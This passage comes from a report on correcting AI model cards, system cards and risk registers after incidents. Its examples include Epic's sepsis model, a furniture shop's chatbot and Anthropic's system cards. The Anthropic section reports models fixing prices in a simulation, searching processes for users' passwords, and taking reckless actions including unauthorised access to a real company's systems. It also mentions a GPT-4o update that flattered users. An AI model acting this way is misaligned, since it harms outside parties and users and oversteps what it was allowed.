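| Stays with sepsis | 18% | 6.6% |
| Alert threshold | 5 | 6 |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | 66% | 33% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 44% | 12% |

Much of the gap in the last row comes from prevalence. The Colorado figures imply a specificity of about 81%. At a hospital where 6.6% of stays involve sepsis, a model with that specificity and 66% sensitivity would be right in about 20% of its alerts. A hospital that planned for 44% of alerts to be correct would have been badly wrong even if the model had worked as well there. The rest of the fall, from 20% to 12%, reflects weaker detection at Michigan, though the two teams also defined sepsis differently.

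### False at release

That difference in definition accounts for much of the dispute. Bennett and colleagues used diagnosis codes for sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic had also developed its model from billing codes, although hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

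Singh said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis. The AUC could be correct for the question Epic had asked. But hospitals were buying an early warning, and for that purpose the claim that the AUC tracked the harm was false from the day of release.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that tested this directly. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect the model was relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and treatments in the record.

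Bennett and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that, in Colorado, the model reached its threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. They still concluded that the model was moderately accurate, which was correct by the measure they had chosen.

A performance claim that is true at one hospital can also be false at another from the start. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish among very sick patients.

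The remedy for a claim that was false at release is a better test. Epic could have scored only the predictions made before clinicians acted, at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Monitoring the same misleading AUC after release would not have helped, because it could have stayed at 0.8 for years.

### False later

The arrival of COVID-19 made another claim false. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, largely because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

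A change in the mix of patients explains part of this. If none of the patients who disappeared had set off alerts, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The increase to 21% required more alerts, and therefore sicker patients or patients whose illness resembled sepsis closely enough to trigger the model. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been no more or less accurate than the old ones. But the claim that staff could handle the volume no longer held. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses had complained.

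No test in 2018 could have shown this, but monitoring could have caught it early. If the hospitals had adopted a UL 4600-style indicator, they could have set a limit of 12% on the share of patients setting off an alert on a given day. The average share across the 24 hospitals was 11% in the second week after the first case and 15% in the third. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its own first COVID-19 patient, so the indicator might have given about a week's notice. However, the 12% limit is easy to choose in hindsight, and a stricter one might have produced false alarms.

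To tell which kind of false claim they have, reviewers can repeat the corrected test on data from before the release. If the claim fails there too, it was false at release. If it fails only on the recent data, something changed later, and the two sums above can show whether it was the mix of cases or the performance within groups. Some systems fail in both ways, as Epic's did.

The evidence for monitoring is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five did not formally evaluate it, and only nine evaluated it in live use.

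### What Epic changed, and what later validations found

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). By that account, the study did not prompt the redesign, but the changes do address the claims that had failed. Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires suspected infection and organ damage. It also replaced a simple weighted formula with a model that combines many small decision trees, and let each health system tune that model on its own patients.

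In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the new version. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The new version therefore performed well on a test much like the one that had revealed the old version's weaknesses.

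The alerts improved less. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, about twice the old version's share. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, at 0.92, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet a larger share of alerts was correct in Oregon (26% versus 20%) because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that uses another hospital's threshold may get very different results.

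The 60% figure also needs recomputing. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of all sepsis cases, although no system could have given much warning for patients who arrived so ill.

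Epic's own figures for the new version have held up better than those for the old. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing staff the results. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, compared with the 0.84 to 0.88 Epic had reported. The same scores gave AUCs of 0.85 and 0.94 under two other accepted definitions, so an AUC means little unless the definition of sepsis is stated. No more than half of the alerts were correct, however high the threshold was set.

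Researchers at Tufts Medicine in Boston tested the new version without local tuning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospital stays using the usual method, which takes one score per stay. For a patient with sepsis, that score was the highest from the eight hours before onset, a window nobody can identify in advance. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and false alerts per correct one rose from 6 to 24. The lack of local tuning may explain part of the weaker result, since the health systems in the four-site study did much better on a similar test.

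The Tufts data also provide real numbers for the weighted sum. Among stays without sepsis, the model's false alarm rate was 0.8% for patients under 34, 8.9% for those aged 34 to 69 and 32.2% for those over 69. Weighting these rates by each group's share of these stays gives an overall rate of 0.246 × 0.8% + 0.519 × 8.9% + 0.235 × 32.2% = 12.4%. The oldest group accounts for less than a quarter of these stays but about 61% of the false alarms. If another hospital had the same rate for each age group, but half of its stays without sepsis involved patients over 69 and a tenth involved patients under 34, its overall rate would be 19.7%.

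The claim that a human will catch errors is weaker when there are so many alerts. Hospitals often let staff mute a patient's alerts for some hours after a false alarm, which is a sensible way to relieve overworked nurses. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later warnings about patients who did develop sepsis.

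None of these figures measure whether patients live longer. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version. They warn that the study selected its patients by billing codes, and that staff looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which by itself lowers the death rate.

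The better version has also been slow to replace the old one. In August 2025, three years after its release, 95 health care organisations were using it, according to Epic, and more than 100 were still using the original.

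## Updating model cards and system cards

A corrected performance claim helps the hospitals that still use Epic's original model only if it reaches them. Such corrections should appear in the model card or, for AI laboratories' major models, the *system card*, a longer report on a model's safety and capabilities.

### Which finding changes which field

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for a model card. The table lists the fields an incident is most likely to change, with examples from the furniture shop and from Epic's model.

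| Field | What it records | A finding that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version this is and how it differs from earlier ones | The failure occurs in some versions only |
| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind | Hospitals want an early warning, but the sepsis model mostly recognises cases that doctors already suspect |
| Out-of-scope use | Related tasks for which people should not use the model | People rely on the model for a task nobody tested |
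| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that affect performance | Patients over 69 set off far more false alarms than younger ones |
| Metrics | The measures and thresholds, and the reasons for choosing them | The AUC included scores from after doctors had begun treatment |
| Evaluation data | The test sets and the reasons for choosing them | Every test question had an answer in the shop's policy document |
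| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice | The chatbot makes promises that no policy supports |

The proposal has no separate section for limitations, so known failures have to go under caveats or ethical considerations. Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020), which presented software for filling in cards, recommended a limitations section listing the kinds of data on which a model does badly and ways to reduce the problem.

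Mitchell and colleagues meant the out-of-scope field for uses that people might confuse with the intended one, and compared it to the warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). After an incident, a developer may be tempted to list the failure in this field, which makes it the user's mistake. A warning works when the user can choose another tool, but the furniture shop's customers will ask the chatbot about late orders even if the shop declares those questions out of scope. The failure is therefore a limitation within the intended use, and it needs a safeguard.

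One of the two sample cards in the original proposal documents a failure that users discovered. It covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a Jigsaw service that scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem. Some users had noticed that the first version handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly. The card therefore lists identity terms as a factor. For the evaluation data, the testers inserted different identity terms into the same sentence templates, so that a difference in scores has to come from the term. The card shows the results for version 1 beside those for version 5, which performs much more evenly across the terms. It also includes a warning that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

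### One entry before and after an incident

Suppose the furniture shop's card originally listed this limitation: "The chatbot may occasionally give inaccurate answers. Please check important information." This warning is true of every chatbot, and nobody at the shop could act on it.

To replace it, the engineers write 600 different questions that the policy document does not cover and ask the current version of the chatbot each one. Sixty answers contain an unsupported promise, and the automatic check stops 30 of them. The new entry might look like this.

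| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Condition | The customer asks about something the policy document does not cover, such as a late or damaged order |
| Failure | The chatbot promises a refund, discount or warranty that the shop does not offer |
| Measured rate | 60 of 600 test answers (10%; 95% confidence interval 8% to 13%). The automatic check missed 30 of the 60 |
| Affected versions | Measured in 1.2. Presumed in 1.0 and 1.1, which used the same model and policy document |
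| Dates | First report January 12, 2026; measurement January 20, 2026 |
| Safeguard | Staff approve any promise of money before the customer sees it |

The rate applies only to the chatbot's answers under that condition, so it stays valid when the mix of questions changes, as it did during the courier strike, as long as the uncovered questions resemble those in the test.

The line on versions separates what the engineers measured from what they assume. The dates show whether the measurement came before or after a change to the chatbot. The entry should include the safeguard because somebody will eventually propose removing it, perhaps to save staff time, and will need to know which failure it prevents.

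### What published cards contain

Few public cards have entries like this. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) checked the documentation of 132 models from companies, GitHub and Hugging Face for 22 kinds of information based on the original proposal. Only 32% of the documents mentioned out-of-scope uses, and fewer than 10% described how the developer had dealt with ethical problems. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information were missing from more than half of the documents. The researchers counted even vague information as present, so the documents were probably less useful than these figures suggest. Google's toolkit had made little difference by then, at least on GitHub, where they found only one repository that had used it to produce a card.

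They also found a good example in Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces in images. Nvidia warns in the card that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark conditions. A buyer can compare those limits with what a car park camera records. Incident investigators can also measure how often the model fails under each condition.

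A much larger study, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), compared what developers warn about with what goes wrong. The researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had one, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Most of the duplicates came from 52,983 cards in which the developer had left Hugging Face's template unchanged, with its request for information about risks unanswered. Removing these and cards that only referred to another card left 9,668 with real content about risks, about 2% of the total.

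They used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from these cards and sort them into categories. They then sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database in the same way.

| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limited capability | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
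| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The gap is largest for malicious use. It made up 17% of the risks in a large collection of academic research, a higher share than developers gave it but still lower than its share of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The closest warning Rao and colleagues cite from the cards is "outputs realistic faces", for a video-generation model. They consider it too broad to help anyone prevent harm, and argue that a risk entry should at least describe the situation in which the harm might occur.

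The comparison is weakened by its reliance on news reports for most of the incidents, since the news is more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a classifier that fails on long texts. Many incidents also involved commercial products rather than the models on Hugging Face, so the developers who left out fraud were often not the ones whose models were used for it. GPT-4o's categories agreed with a human check 84% of the time, which makes the small difference for misinformation unreliable. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 4% and 22%. Incidents are an especially valuable source for this part of a card because developers mostly record the faults they see while testing a model, and people who set out to misuse it rarely take part in those tests.

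Risk documentation had also worsened since October 2022, when 17% of cards had a section on risks and the sections with original content were longer. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers increasingly adapt an existing model and reuse its documentation.

### Why corrections may not reach derived models

Developers now usually make a new model by adapting an existing one. They can train it further on a narrower task (*fine-tuning*), compress it to run on cheaper hardware (*quantization*) or merge it with another model. The new model may inherit the original's faults, but it gets its own page and model card.

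Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced parent-child relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters. Around 30% of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that software wrote at least part of them.

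A shorter card isn't always a worse one, because the child model may cover fewer tasks and its card can refer readers to the parent's. Laufer and colleagues measured length and wording, but did not follow individual corrections from one card to the next. A correction can get lost because Hugging Face stores each card as a separate text file in the model's own folder. The child's developer copies, generates or writes that file when publishing the model. If the parent's developer later discovers a failure and edits the parent's card, the child's card still has the old text, and the child's developer may have moved on to other work.

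Derived models can be several steps from the original. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derived models on Hugging Face, spread over five generations. If the developer at each step had an even chance of passing on a correction, the correction would reach a model four steps from the original only about 6% of the time (0.5 to the power of 4). The even chance is an assumption and may be too high, since some developers drop even legal requirements and are unlikely to take more care over a voluntary warning. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who shares a derived model to include a copy of that licence. Yet when developers of derived models changed the licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't require this. Overall, parent and child had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 pairs.

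After copying the corrected entry, the child's developer also has to repeat the measurement, because the parent's 10% may be wrong for the child if further training has removed the fault or made it worse. Repeating it is possible only if the parent's developer has published the test along with the result. Until the child is tested, its card could carry the entry with the status "found in the parent, not yet tested here". Hugging Face could automatically display the parent's current limitations on a derived model's page, because the page usually includes a machine-readable link to the parent.

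Many models have no card to correct. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found no card for 753,881 of the 2,305,649 models it counted on Hugging Face in December 2025, about a third.

### What Anthropic changes in a system card after release

AI laboratories publish far longer documentation for their major models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, has more than 300 pages. Like several of the company's other cards, it opens with a changelog, so outsiders can see what Anthropic considered worth correcting.

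Most of the corrections are small. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrects the first author of a paper in a footnote. An entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test. One day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. It also updated its account of an outside research group's findings to match the latest version of the group's report.

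Such changelogs save readers a lot of work. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), an entry in a tracker of changes to company documents, counted 251 modified sentences in the Sonnet 5 card on July 14, 2026. It rated the update low in severity, and apart from a new changelog, the changes it describes are corrections to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. A reader with only a computer comparison of the two versions would have had to check all 251 sentences to find out whether any of the changes mattered.

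The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has the most substantial changes. Two days after its release on June 9, Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with developing other advanced AI models, because it had changed those safeguards. It kept a discussion of the initial version, labelled as such, but deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with that version as no longer relevant. The footnote was irrelevant to new customers, but it could have been important to somebody investigating how Fable 5 had behaved on June 10. The changelog mentions the deletion but doesn't reproduce the text.

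On June 25, Anthropic corrected the card's summary, which had rated the model's alignment risk "low", to match the "very low" rating in the detailed section. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a website with short summaries of its models, that it raised its estimate from very low to low in August because the incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

That revision appeared in a separate *Risk Report*. According to the Opus 4.8 card, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models at the time of publication, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes the latest risk assessment. The summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in September and October, repeat the new rating and the reason for it. Anthropic therefore documented the lesson mainly in a company-wide report and in the documents of models that had no part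 in the incidents.

The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card online on July 22, eight days before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, still had the rating "very low". It is unclear whether Anthropic has amended the card since. Two of the other models involved would be hard to cover in a system card. One was an unreleased research model, and Anthropic publishes system cards for major releases. The other was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's cards normally report tests of the final version.

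Anthropic has a good case for amending the Mythos 5 card, because the incidents changed what it knew about a limitation it had already listed. The card's summary lists "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals" among the things the model sometimes does. Earlier tests had produced fairly mild examples. Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' passwords and keys. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that the behaviour in the incidents was more severe than anything it had reported in its system cards.

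Anthropic has the material for a much more precise entry. The entry could specify the condition as a cybersecurity exercise in which the model has internet access but has been told it does not. It could give the 82% rate of severely harmful actions from the simulated version of the incident and explain how the test was set up. It could also list the safeguards that would have applied in ordinary use. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's filters for blocking cyberattacks would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth, but the models ran without those filters, as is standard in such tests.

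Anthropic has instead promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models beyond the system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. Regular reports would be better than announcements after a crisis. But unless the old cards link to the reports, a customer who looks up the Mythos 5 card will have to know already that the reports exist.

### Dated snapshot or maintained record

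These choices reflect a disagreement about what a card is for. Some see it as a dated snapshot of what the developer knew and claimed when it released the model, so later discoveries belong elsewhere. Others see it as a maintained record that should contain the best current information about the model for as long as people use it.

Investigators have good reason to want a snapshot. If Epic had replaced its original AUC with a lower figure after the Michigan study, nobody could have checked what hospitals had relied on when they bought the model. A developer that quietly edits an old card can also make a failure look like a known limitation that users ignored.

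People choosing a model need a record that is kept up to date. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to update the card with each new release, and suggested that the version field could help users link known bugs to the right versions. Their proposal does not settle what should happen when somebody discovers a failure between releases, which is when most incidents come to light. Bhat and colleagues warn that developers keep improving their models, often with new data, so the card may no longer match the model. Anthropic promised to update its first report on the 2026 incidents if any details changed. After an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to state known limitations with each update.

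One reasonable objection to updating cards after incidents is the work involved. Between late May and early October 2026, Anthropic published system cards for at least six releases, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Repeating every test in every card after each incident would be impossible. Smaller developers have fewer people to do the work, and Bhat and colleagues note that teams often sacrifice good documentation to release a product sooner. Their remedy, a tool called DocML, displays the card's sections beside the code while a developer builds the model. In a lab study with 16 participants, it led people to manage their documentation better and think harder about ethical problems, but the study couldn't show whether they would still be updating the card a year later.

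An incident usually changes only a few entries in a model card or system card. A company can correct the author credited in a footnote, and it can also add a paragraph about unauthorised access to a real company's systems.

Fear of liability may be the harder obstacle. A dated entry proves that the developer knew about a failure, and an injured customer's lawyer could use it to argue that the developer should have withdrawn the model. The developer's own lawyers may prefer a vague warning such as "may occasionally give inaccurate answers". Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because an entry that lawyers remove from a draft leaves no public trace. Vague wording also carries a legal risk. The post-mortem, the test results and the emails about them already show what the developer knew, and a court may be able to obtain them. A developer that knew of a specific danger but published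 only a general warning could be in a worse position than one that warned its users promptly. How the two risks compare depends on the country and the product.

Versioned entries can satisfy both investigators and current users. The developer adds new text with a date, the affected versions and a link to the incident, and keeps the old text below it or in an archive. The front of the card lists only current limitations. The furniture shop would keep its original sentence about occasional inaccurate answers, marked "replaced January 20, 2026", and would list a later chatbot version's measured rate beside the 10%. Anthropic's changelogs already supply the dates, but for a complete record the company would also need to keep the deleted text and add entries for what it learns after release, as well as for mistakes in the original document.

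Anthropic has previously done something close to this. Its list of *Model cards* includes a card for the Claude 3 models with an addendum for version 3.5, which extended the card instead of replacing it. A developer could issue a similar addendum after an incident without changing the original tests.

Versioning preserves only what a developer chooses to write. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and recommended using outside audits alongside cards.

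## Updating the risk register

The developer's own staff use the risk register to decide which risks deserve money and attention first, whereas the model card is for customers and outside developers. An incident can show that the register omitted a risk, or that it listed the risk with the wrong likelihood, a safeguard that doesn't work, or an owner who can't fix the cause.

### One entry, field by field

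The furniture shop's register already had a row for a chatbot that misquotes the policy. After the refund incident, the shop added a second row.

| Field | Existing row, before the incident | New row, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Chatbot misquotes the shop's policy | Chatbot makes a promise that no policy supports |
| Condition | None recorded | Customer asks about something the policy document doesn't cover |
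| Likelihood | Unlikely | 1 in 400 answers, before staff approval (estimated) |
| Severity | Low | About $40 a promise (estimated from two cases) |
| Safeguards | Policy document: strong | Automatic check: weak, missed 30 of 60 bad promises. Staff approval of promises of money: not yet tested |
| Owner | Support manager | Support manager, with a named editor for the policy document |
| Next review | January 2027 | April 20, 2026, or sooner after another report, a new model version or a jump in questions the policy doesn't cover |
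| Evidence | None | Post-mortem, model card entry, test results |

A failure needs its own row when its cause differs from those already listed and it calls for a different safeguard. If the chatbot had misread a rule that was in the policy document, the existing row would have covered the incident, and the shop would only have raised that row's likelihood rating. If every incident gets a new row, the register soon duplicates the incident log, and nobody can use it to set priorities.

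Updating the ratings for the failed safeguard often takes the most work, because several rows may depend on it. The shop had also listed the policy document as its protection against wrong warranty terms and outdated delivery times, so it has to lower the rating in those rows too. Errors in these ratings can have large effects. If staff believed the automatic check stopped 95% of bad promises but it stops only 50%, ten times as many reach customers as they expected.

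The severity rating may not change, since an incident can confirm that the shop had already judged the harm correctly. But a lucky outcome is no reason to lower it. The late sofa cost the shop one delivery fee, while an invented ten-year warranty could cost it the price of the sofa. The support manager also remains the owner of the risk, because replacing her wouldn't fix the document. She had nobody responsible for adding the missing entries.

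The register should list conditions that trigger a review as well as a review date. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets AI safety laws, OpenAI documents why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. For the shop, the courier strike would be such a condition. Sidhu and colleagues also propose that people reporting an incident mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. In the register, the $40 figure, a guess from two cases, would be marked as estimated so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement.

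### Revising the likelihood

Staff can't update the word "unlikely" in any consistent way, but they can update a rate. Suppose a company supplies chatbots to hundreds of online shops, and its register includes the risk that a chatbot shows one customer another customer's order. Call the unknown rate λ incidents per million sessions. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the number k in t million sessions follows a *Poisson distribution*:

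P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

The company also needs a *prior*, a description of what it believed about λ before the new evidence. A *gamma distribution* is convenient because its two parameters, a and b, have a simple meaning: the prior is worth a incidents in b million sessions. Its density is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ). Multiplying this by the Poisson formula gives λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + t)λ), apart from constants, which is another gamma distribution. The whole update is therefore two additions, and the new expected rate is

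(a + k) / (b + t).

If the prior is equivalent to 2 incidents in 2 million sessions, the company expects 1 per million. If it then sees 3 incidents in the next million sessions, the estimate rises to (2 + 3) / (2 + 1), or about 1.7 per million. On these assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 0.5 and 3.4 per million. The range before the incidents was 0.1 to 2.8, so the estimate has risen but is still uncertain. The register should include the range, because a safeguard may be worth buying at 3.4 incidents per million but not at 0.5.

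The answer depends on the prior's strength as well as its mean. All three priors below have a mean rate of 1 per million.

| Prior | Estimate after 3 incidents in 1 million sessions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 incidents in 0.2 million sessions | 2.7 per million |
| 2 incidents in 2 million sessions | 1.7 per million |
| 20 incidents in 20 million sessions | 1.1 per million |

The strong prior is justified if the company has watched 20 million sessions on a similar system. If the prior is a guess from a launch meeting, the company should use a weak one so that the new data dominates the estimate. It should also write the prior down before anything goes wrong, because a team under pressure can otherwise pick one so strong that the incidents barely change the estimate. When colleagues disagree about the prior, they can try two or three and see whether the decision changes, which it often won't.

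Old sessions also become less relevant when the model changes. The company could give them half weight. The prior would then count as 1 incident in 1 million sessions, and the updated rate would be (1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2 incidents per million.

The count can be harder to agree on than the prior. Suppose a single software fault mixed up the records of all three customers within one hour. The incidents weren't independent, and if the company counts them as one event, the estimate is (2 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 1 per million, the same as the prior estimate. Sidhu and colleagues list whether to count repeated failures as one incident or many among the open problems. For a register, it makes sense to count separate events under likelihood and record the number of people each one affected under severity.

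Unreported cases, by contrast, raise the estimated rate. If only one in five affected customers complains, both before and after the update, the real rate is about 8.3 per million. The company can estimate the share who complain by checking a random sample of logs for unreported leaks.

### Counting near misses

Three incidents are very little data, but near misses can supply more. Suppose a filter checks every order record before the chatbot displays it, and in the same million sessions the chatbot fetched the wrong record 40 times. The filter stopped 37 of these, and customers saw the other three.

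Counting the near misses as incidents would give (2 + 40) / 3 = 14 per million, more than eight times the earlier estimate, even though customers never saw 37 of those records. The company should instead estimate separately how often the chatbot fetches a wrong record and how often the filter fails to block one. When it tests the filter on 1,000 planted wrong records, the filter misses 50, or 5%, so the expected rate of incidents is 40 × 5% = 2 per million.

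This estimate uses 40 wrong fetches and 50 filter failures, so its standard error is about 21% of its value, compared with about 58% for a rate based on three incidents alone. The method also works before any customer has been harmed. Its weakness is that the planted records may be easier to catch than the real ones.

Near-miss counts also depend on how hard people look for near misses. They often rise after a company installs a better monitor or persuades staff that reporting is safe, even if the system hasn't changed. A sudden fall to zero may mean that the monitor has stopped working.

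### Red, amber and green

Many registers combine likelihood and severity in a *risk matrix*, a grid whose cells are coloured red, amber or green. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same colour to risks of very different sizes, and can even give the smaller of two risks a worse colour.

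The furniture shop could run into both problems. Suppose its matrix treats 10 to 100 cases a year as medium likelihood and more than 100 as high, and treats losses of $50 to $500 per case as medium severity and anything above as high. High likelihood with low severity is amber, and medium likelihood with high severity is red. The chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and makes an unsupported promise in one of every 400, or 300 a year. At $40 each, these promises cost $12,000 a year and are rated amber. The chatbot also books 12 deliveries a year to the wrong address, at $600 each. These errors are rated red, although they cost less in total, at $7,200 a year.

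A manager who addresses the red cells first will start with the smaller risk. During the courier strike, the cost of unsupported promises rises sixfold, to an annual rate of $72,000, but their cell stays amber because their likelihood was already in the top band.

Cox showed that risk matrices can do worse than choosing at random when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many AI products fit that pattern because they often give slightly wrong answers and occasionally fail disastrously. He also pointed out that two people can rate the same risk differently, because each has to choose a single severity band for an outcome that might cost $10 or $10,000.

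The usual replacement is to record frequency and loss as numerical ranges, then compare safeguards by how much loss each prevents relative to its cost. Unsupported promises cost the shop $1,000 a month. If staff approval stops 80% of them and takes $300 of staff time a month, it saves $500 a month. For risks that are usually cheap but occasionally ruinous, the danger isn't visible in the average loss, so the register should also give the chance that a year's losses will exceed what the company could survive.

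Numbers are harder to defend for catastrophes that have never happened, and a made-up probability of 0.01% can be mistaken for a measurement. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of several catastrophic risks, but it bases its thresholds on tiers that describe what a model can do. Its highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Testers can gather evidence on whether a model fits that description, which makes it clearly better than a rating of "high". However, the tiers don't show how often harm is likely to occur, and OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory.

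After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Because the rating has no number attached, outsiders can tell that the estimate rose but not whether it doubled or increased a hundredfold.

### Bringing in other organisations' incidents

A developer can also update its register after someone else's failure, which is far less damaging than waiting for its own. Sidhu and colleagues describe how public collections of incidents differ in what they accept.

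| Collection | What counts as an incident | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | Includes submissions from the public |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | An event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Reputable news media |
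| AIAAIC Repository | An event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm | Includes submissions from the public |

Under these definitions, an AI agent's failed attempt to break into a real company could qualify for the AI Incident Database as near harm, but it wouldn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident. The word "alleged" lets the database include a case before anyone has established the facts, so cases are added sooner but are less certain.

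All three depend heavily on what becomes public. This bias also weakened the comparison of model cards with recorded incidents. Software used inside companies gets less coverage than consumer products, and small harms to many people, such as a chatbot mispricing insurance by 2% for a million people, may never be reported. The number of reports can also rise because more people use AI or because editors are more interested in it.

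Press reports also rarely include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so thirty articles about invented refunds can't go into the gamma calculation. They are good evidence that a risk exists and of how bad it can get, so they can justify a new row or a higher severity, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely it is.

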